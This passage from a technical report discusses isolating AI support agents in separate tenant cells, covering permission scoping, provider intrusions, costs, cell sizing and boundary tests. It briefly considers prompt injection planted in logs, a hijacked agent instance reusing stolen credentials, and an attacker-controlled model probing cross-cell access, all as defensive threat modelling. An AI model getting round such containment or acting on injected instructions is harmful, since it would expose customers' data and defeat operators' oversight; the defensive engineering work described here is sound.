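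The score gives credit for every permission removed, including those the task required, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the combined method withheld at least one permission that the agent needed. At that rate, 2,300 of the support company's 10,000 monthly tickets would fail or wait for a person. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and grant permissions with a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

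At the same settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission less often than the small model (11% of tasks versus 21%) but granted an unneeded one more often (42% versus 23%).

Noyan also tried rules against dangerous pairs of permissions. When the rules were applied to everything a department may do, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Nearly all the blocked tasks would have used only one permission of the pair. Noyan concludes that a system should apply such rules when the agent tries to use the second permission, as Muruaga's gateway does.

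All the test tasks were legitimate, so the results do not show what an attacker could obtain with a misleading description. A support company faces this risk because its customers write the tickets. The company could have the model read a task type chosen by its own staff or software, and take the list of cells from the sign-in token or the inventory.

### How service providers enter their customers' systems

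Companies that manage other businesses' computers had to solve this problem for their human staff. Many look after customers' Microsoft accounts, where each customer has a separate tenant with its own users and settings. Under Microsoft's older arrangement, these companies could hold Global Administrator, the most powerful role, in a customer's tenant indefinitely, according to Microsoft's *Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) API overview*.

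An agent with a standing credential for every cell would give anyone who took it over access to all of them. Two intrusions show the danger, though neither involved an AI agent. In the first, which the security company CrowdStrike investigated, a group it calls Murky Panda and links to China took over a user account at a provider. The account belonged to a user group with Global Administrator rights in the tenants of all the provider's customers. The intruders then entered a customer's tenant and obtained rights that included reading email. In the second, a software supplier's application used one secret to enter all its customers' systems, and the same intruders used that secret to read customers' email.

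Microsoft's newer arrangement, granular delegated admin privileges, gives a provider a separate relationship with each customer. According to Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)*, the customer must explicitly grant the access, which is limited to particular roles and a set period.

The limits are looser than they sound, because a relationship can last two years and then be extended automatically by six months at a time. Microsoft tells providers that turning on automatic renewal for an existing relationship doesn't require the customer's consent, but it isn't available for relationships that include the Global Administrator role. A customer can end the relationship at any time.

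A provider can also undo the separation on its own side. Microsoft lets a provider put all its staff in one group that manages every customer, or assign separate groups to different customers. If one group manages 200 customers, a single stolen staff account gives access to all 200, however carefully each customer limited its own grant. Dividing the customers among 20 groups, with ten customers per group and no one in more than one group, reduces that to ten. The same applies to agents, so a company that sets up separate permissions for each cell should also check that no single identity holds all of them.

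### How AWS limits an agent that investigates outages

AWS DevOps Agent looks for the causes of failures in cloud systems, which often involve several accounts. AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* explains that the agent works within an Agent Space, which defines the accounts the agent can access, the outside tools it can connect to and the people who can use it.

In its advice on running the agent in production, AWS recommends drawing these boundaries around on-call teams, the engineers who respond when something breaks. In its example, an online shop has three production accounts, for its website, application code and databases. One Space covers all three, and another covers the testing accounts. If a team's application depends on systems that another team runs, the first team's Space can include read-only access to the other team's accounts. A Space may therefore cover several cells,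 but only those that one team would have to examine anyway.

This wide view is safer because the agent can do very little with it. According to AWS, the only changes the agent's own tools can make are opening tickets and support cases. Customers can connect other tools, and AWS advises them to allow only read-only ones. Tickets can still leak information, particularly since AWS does not remove personal details from the agent's summaries. The company should therefore restrict who can read the tickets the agent opens.

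The agent's map of an application does not show everything the agent can reach, so AWS tells customers to rely on the permissions attached to the agent's roles. All the Spaces in an account share the account's connections to some outside services, including GitHub and Slack, but each Space selects its own code repositories or channels.

### When delay or missing context does more harm

AWS warns that if a boundary is too narrow and leaves out a critical account, the agent may miss the cause of a failure. If a website slows down because another team changed a database, an agent that sees only the website's account may blame the website and recommend changes that make things worse. AWS also says that too wide a Space slows the agent down because it has more possibilities to consider. AWS gives no measurements for either effect, but customers can test their own boundaries by giving the agent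 a practice incident and seeing what it overlooks.

When customers are already losing service, making an agent wait for permission can do more harm than giving it broad access. Suppose the support company's largest region, with 400 customers, fails twice a year, and an agent must wait 30 minutes each time for permission to move them. Customers lose 400 customer-hours of service a year to the wait. Suppose a standing credential would avoid the wait but carry a 1% chance each year of an error or attack that takes all 1,000 customers offline for a day. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × 24 = 240 customer-hours a year, so the standing credential does less harm on average, though its worst case is much worse. At a 2% chance, the expected loss would be 480 customer-hours, more than the wait causes.

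The company can avoid most of both losses by approving the move in advance. It writes the procedure as a fixed template and prepares a credential that can only move customers between regions. A separate service issues the credential when several independent monitors all show that the region has failed. If that takes one minute, the wait adds up to about 13 customer-hours a year. The agent doesn't have this authority on ordinary days, and an attacker trying to trigger the move would have to deceive the monitors as well as the agent.

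Tracing an intruder is the strongest case for an agent that can see every cell, because nobody knows in advance which cells matter, and an investigator who has to request approval for each one may fall behind. The support company could let the agent read security logs from all 20 cells for the length of the investigation, with customers' messages removed. Because the intruder may have planted a prompt injection in the logs, the agent would have no way to change a system or contact the outside world. It would give its list of stolen accounts to an engineer, who would check the list and have a fixed program lock the accounts.

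## What do separate cells cost, and how are they tested?

The support company pays for each cell every month, even if none of its customers sends a ticket. A simple model separates that cost from the cost of the work:

monthly cost = F × n + v × T,

where n is the number of cells, F is the monthly cost of keeping one open, T is the number of tasks and v is the cost of one task.

### A bill for 1, 20 and 1,000 cells

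AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* includes an example much like the support company's agent. Each session lasts ten minutes, with ten model calls and ten tool calls, and the agent spends 90% of that time waiting. Processor time and memory cost $0.0067 per session.

The model costs more. Providers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not a credential. Suppose each of the ten calls sends the model 5,000 tokens and gets 300 back. Google Cloud charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, so the ten calls cost $0.0925. A ticket then costs about 10 cents in total, and 10,000 tickets a month cost $992, however many cells there are.

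The fixed charges below are based on assumed quantities and on AWS prices from *Amazon VPC*, the *Pricing overview* for stored credentials, and the price list for private connections.

| Item in each cell | Price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for outbound internet traffic | $0.045 an hour | $32.85 |
| Public address for the gateway | $0.005 an hour | $3.65 |
| Three private connections to other services | $0.01 an hour each | $21.90 |
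| Five stored credentials | $0.40 a month each | $2.00 |
| Total | | $60.40 |

For 1,000 customers and 10,000 tickets a month, the model gives these totals.

| Cells | Fixed charges | Task charges | Total per month | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $992 | $1,052 | $1.05 |
| 20 | $1,208 | $992 | $2,200 | $2.20 |
| 1,000 | $60,400 | $992 | $61,392 | $61.39 |

With 17 or more cells, the company pays more in fixed charges for the cells than it does to answer tickets. At 100,000 tickets a month, the threshold would be about 165 cells, because the fixed charges would be spread over more tickets.

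AWS issues temporary credentials for its own services at no charge, so the company can give each customer a separate credential without creating 1,000 cells. The extra $59,000 a month would pay for separate networks and stored credentials, which still protect customers if the rules inside a shared cell fail.

### Costs missing from the price list

The table leaves out machines that run all the time and databases, whose price depends on their size. AgentCore's standard sessions have no minimum fee, so an idle cell adds nothing to the session charges. But some agents need a machine that runs all the time, perhaps because they share files or work for days. At the rates in AWS's example, a machine with eight processors costs about $236 a month including the management fee, nearly four times a cell's other fixed charges. With 1,000 cells, each machine would handle ten tickets a month and be idle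 more than 99% of the time.

Each cell also takes staff time. Half an hour of an engineer's time per cell each month, at $100 an hour, would add $1,000 a month for 20 cells and $50,000 for 1,000. If the company runs five tool servers in every cell, 20 cells need 100 servers and 1,000 cells need 5,000. Replacing a stored credential costs nothing on AWS, but someone has to make sure every program using the old one has switched. Updates can also fail in some cells. If an update fails in 1% of 1,000 cells, ten keep the old software, perhaps with a weakness the update was meant to fix. AWS recommends automating deployment from the beginning.

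Tasks that cross cell boundaries add another cost. In the earlier sample of tickets, 20 in every 1,000 crossed a boundary when the company used 20 cells and kept each inside one region. That is 200 tickets a month. If each takes an employee ten extra minutes at $30 an hour, they add $1,000 a month. With one cell per customer, 600 tickets cross a boundary each month and add $3,000.

Separate cells can also slow the agent down, for example by making it wait for a new virtual machine or a credential. The company can measure the delay by sending the same test tickets to one cell and to an undivided copy of the agent, then comparing how long each takes and how many tickets each completes.

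### Reserved capacity and shared models

A company can reserve model capacity so that its requests don't have to wait at busy times. Google measures this capacity in units, each of which handles 675 tokens a second for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with each output token counting as five. Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements* explains that a reservation applies to one project, region, model and version, and that unused capacity doesn't carry over to the next month.

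At the token counts assumed above, the support company uses about 250 adjusted tokens a second on average. If its busiest periods reach five times that, two units are enough for all 1,000 customers. But if each of the 20 cells has its own project and reservation, the company has to buy at least 20 units, and most of that capacity will go unused.

Microsoft has higher minimums, requiring at least 15 units for each global deployment of most OpenAI models it lists. The minimum is 25 or 50 for a regional deployment, which a company may need if the law restricts where it can process data. Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, gives the price of a global unit as $260 on a one-month reservation. At that price, one shared deployment would cost at least $3,900 a month, and 20 separate ones at least $78,000. Microsoft lets several deployments share a reservation's discount, but each one must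 still meet the minimum size.

A cell can run without reserved capacity. According to *Quantitatively Right-Sizing Gemini Provisioned Throughput for Your Workloads*, a post on Google's developer forum, traffic above a reservation moves to ordinary pay-as-you-go service by default. The company could therefore reserve capacity only for customers who can't tolerate delays.

A shared model endpoint costs less than a dedicated one in each tenant's project, but Google Cloud warns that sharing takes more engineering work and may add delay. To limit each tenant's use, Google suggests reading the tenant's identity from the sign-in, counting its use in a fast central store, and rejecting requests over the limit before they reach the model. A gateway with a separate key for each tenant can also enforce these limits.

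Each cell's limit needs to be higher than an equal share of the total capacity. Two Google units handle 1,350 tokens a second, so an equal share for each of 20 cells is 67.5 tokens a second. At that rate, the model would take 16 minutes to process a single ticket. If the company lets any cell use up to a quarter of the total, the same ticket takes just over three minutes, and a runaway agent in one cell still leaves three quarters of the capacity for the others.

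For the support company, a shared endpoint with limits is probably the better choice for most cells, provided it doesn't train the model on customers' records. A customer that needs guaranteed capacity could pay for a dedicated endpoint. Google also suggests dividing the cost of shared systems among tenants equally, in proportion to use, or at fixed rates for different levels of service.

### How large should a cell be?

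AWS says a cell should be large enough to handle the biggest customer's workload and provide economies of scale, but small enough to test at full load. Engineers increase the load on a test cell until it breaks, then set a limit safely below that point. In production, the cell rejects work above the limit, and the company adds cells as it grows.

With agents, the company also has to decide how many customers it is willing to expose to one failure. If tests show that a cell can serve 200 customers, but the company wants no failure to reach more than 50, the limit is 50 customers per cell. Filling each cell only to 40, to leave room for growth, raises the number of cells from 20 to 25 and the fixed charges from $1,208 to $1,510.

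One customer may be too large for any cell. AWS suggests adding a second attribute to the partition key, so the company could divide an airline's tickets by customer number and region. This also limits how much of the airline's own data one instance can reach, but answering a question about the whole airline then requires querying several cells and collecting their answers. AWS notes that a surprising number of customers will pay for a dedicated cell, which could cover the extra fixed cost.

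### Moving customers and keeping the router simple

Customers grow, and a company will sometimes have to move one to another cell. AWS recommends having a way to do this from the first day, and describes four steps:

1. Copy the customer's data to the new cell, while the old cell still holds the official version.
2. Make the new copy the official version.
3. Redirect requests from the old cell to the new one.
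4. Delete the data from the old cell.

The support company should stop the customer's agent sessions before the second step. Otherwise an instance in the old cell could save a change after the switch, and the company would later delete that change. Until the fourth step, a failure in either cell could expose the customer's records. The company also has to remove memories, search entries and stored credentials from the old cell. The old cell's backups will still contain the customer's records until those backups expire.

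In AWS's sample design, the old cell keeps a marker that redirects anyone who still contacts it. AWS says the sample uses as little cryptography as possible and expects companies to replace the cryptography before using the sample in production, so the support company shouldn't copy the sample's sign-in system.

The router needs a rule for finding each customer's cell. One method is to turn the customer number into a large random-looking number, divide it by the number of cells and use the remainder. This spreads customers evenly, but going from 20 cells to 21 would move about 95% of customers to a different cell. A table that lists every customer's cell takes more storage, though very little for 1,000 customers, and the company can add a cell without moving anyone.

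The table also lets the company move a customer whose tickets look malicious into a quarantine cell. If the router uses a formula instead, AWS recommends an override list for such cases. The router can keep the table in memory so it keeps working when the control plane fails. It shouldn't include a language model, because it shouldn't interpret tickets.

### Trying to cross a boundary

The company can test the boundaries by adding a fictional customer to every cell, so that a failed test exposes no real customer's data. A test program uses the credential that an instance in cell 9 receives to try to read and change the fictional customer's record in cell 10.

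The refusal must come from the database, storage service or tool server that holds the record. An agent declining an engineer's request to open the record shows only how one model responded to one request. The test program sends the request regardless of what a model would do, because it stands in for a model that an attacker controls completely.

Each test also needs a matching request that should succeed, because a refusal may mean only that the program used the wrong address or that the database was down. The program should repeat the request with cell 10's own credential.

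With 20 cells, there are 380 pairs of a starting cell and a target cell. Testing reads and writes on five kinds of resource for each pair takes 3,800 requests, which a program can easily send after every change. With 1,000 cells, the same test takes almost ten million requests. The company could instead test each cell against ten others chosen at random, but this test would have only about a 1% chance of finding a mistaken permission that lets one cell into just one other.

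The company can check network routes separately. AWS charges $0.10 to analyse the connection between two machines, so checking one connection for each of the 380 combinations costs $38. A blocked connection doesn't rule out access through the cloud provider's own interfaces, as with the default roles Unit 42 examined.

Fixed access rules normally produce the same result every time, so one refusal is good evidence that the route the program tested is blocked. Routes that nobody thought to test, such as a shared refund queue, may still be open.

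### Planting records that should never travel

Marker records can reveal some of those untested routes. The company gives each cell invented records with unique names and numbers, then looks for them in other cells' answers, memories, search indexes and logs, and in outgoing messages. If a name that exists only in cell 9 appears in cell 10, data has leaked between the cells, and the test detects this even if nobody knows the route.

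If a cell holds only a few markers, most small leaks won't include one. Suppose a cell holds 50,000 records, one of them a marker, and 100 records leak at random. The chance that the marker is among them is 0.2%. With 500 markers, the chance that at least one leaks rises to about 63%. The company should spread the markers among its customers, because a leak may involve only one customer's records.

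Finding no markers doesn't prove that nothing leaked. An agent might pass on a summary without the unique name, or a total that reveals a customer's spending. Instructions can also pass from one cell to another without any record moving. The company also has to exclude markers from invoices and reports, and make sure no agent can send a real payment to an invented customer.

Some shared systems will contain every cell's markers by design. For example, AWS's sample streams changes from all cells into one central data store. In that case, the test is whether an agent in any cell can read the store.

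### Listing every credential an instance can get

An engineer should list what a running instance could use, including the credentials in its files, settings and memory, the roles it can take on, and the credentials another service would issue on request. The list should also include tool servers that act with their own authority, because an instance that can't read a payment key may still be able to use it through one of them.

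The engineer then has to find out what each credential gives access to, because its name or intended purpose can be misleading, as it would have been for PocketOS's token. It is best to check the permissions with the service that issued the credential, and to test destructive permissions only on invented data.

The list is correct only on the day someone makes it, because a customer may paste a password into a ticket the next day, or an engineer may leave a token in a shared file. Automatic scans can find many of these credentials, but they may miss ones in unusual formats.

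### Switching off one cell

To find hidden dependencies, the company can disable cell 9 at a quiet time and check that customers in the other 19 cells can still sign in, ask questions and receive refunds. If refunds stop in cell 10, that cell may be using a tool server in cell 9. The company should also switch off the control plane for a while. This may delay the opening of cell 21, but the existing cells and the router should keep working.

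This test shows whether the cells can run independently, but not whether they keep data apart. Twenty cells would pass even if they all held the old credential for 1,000 customers. A cell that stops completely may also be easier to handle than one that slows down or returns wrong answers. AWS therefore advises companies to consider both partial and complete failure of each component, and to record the likely causes and remedies in a worksheet.

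The company can use the same exercise to practise containing a hijacked instance. Shutting down cell 9's virtual machines doesn't necessarily cancel credentials already copied from them. An engineer can keep a test credential from before the shutdown and time how long it keeps working. If credentials last 15 minutes and can't be cancelled early, an attacker could keep using a stolen one for almost 15 minutes after the shutdown.

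### Which tests to repeat after a change

A new model shouldn't change the result of any test that leaves the model out. But it may try routes that the old one ignored, so the company should also run the complete agent on ordinary and misleading tickets. It should repeat these trials many times because the model's behaviour varies.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Trials with the complete agent, followed by a search for markers |
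| New or updated tool | Reads and writes across cells through that tool, and the credential list |
| Changed role, policy or cell template | All reads and writes across cells, and the credential list |
| New cell or moved customer | Reads and writes to and from the cells involved, and a search for leftover records |
| New shared service | A search for markers, and a trial with the service switched off |

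The company can make each change in a cell that holds only invented customers, run the tests there, and then release the change to the other cells. It should still test the live cells afterwards, since a setting in one of them may differ from the template. It should also run the main tests on a schedule, because a cloud provider can change a service even when the company changes nothing.
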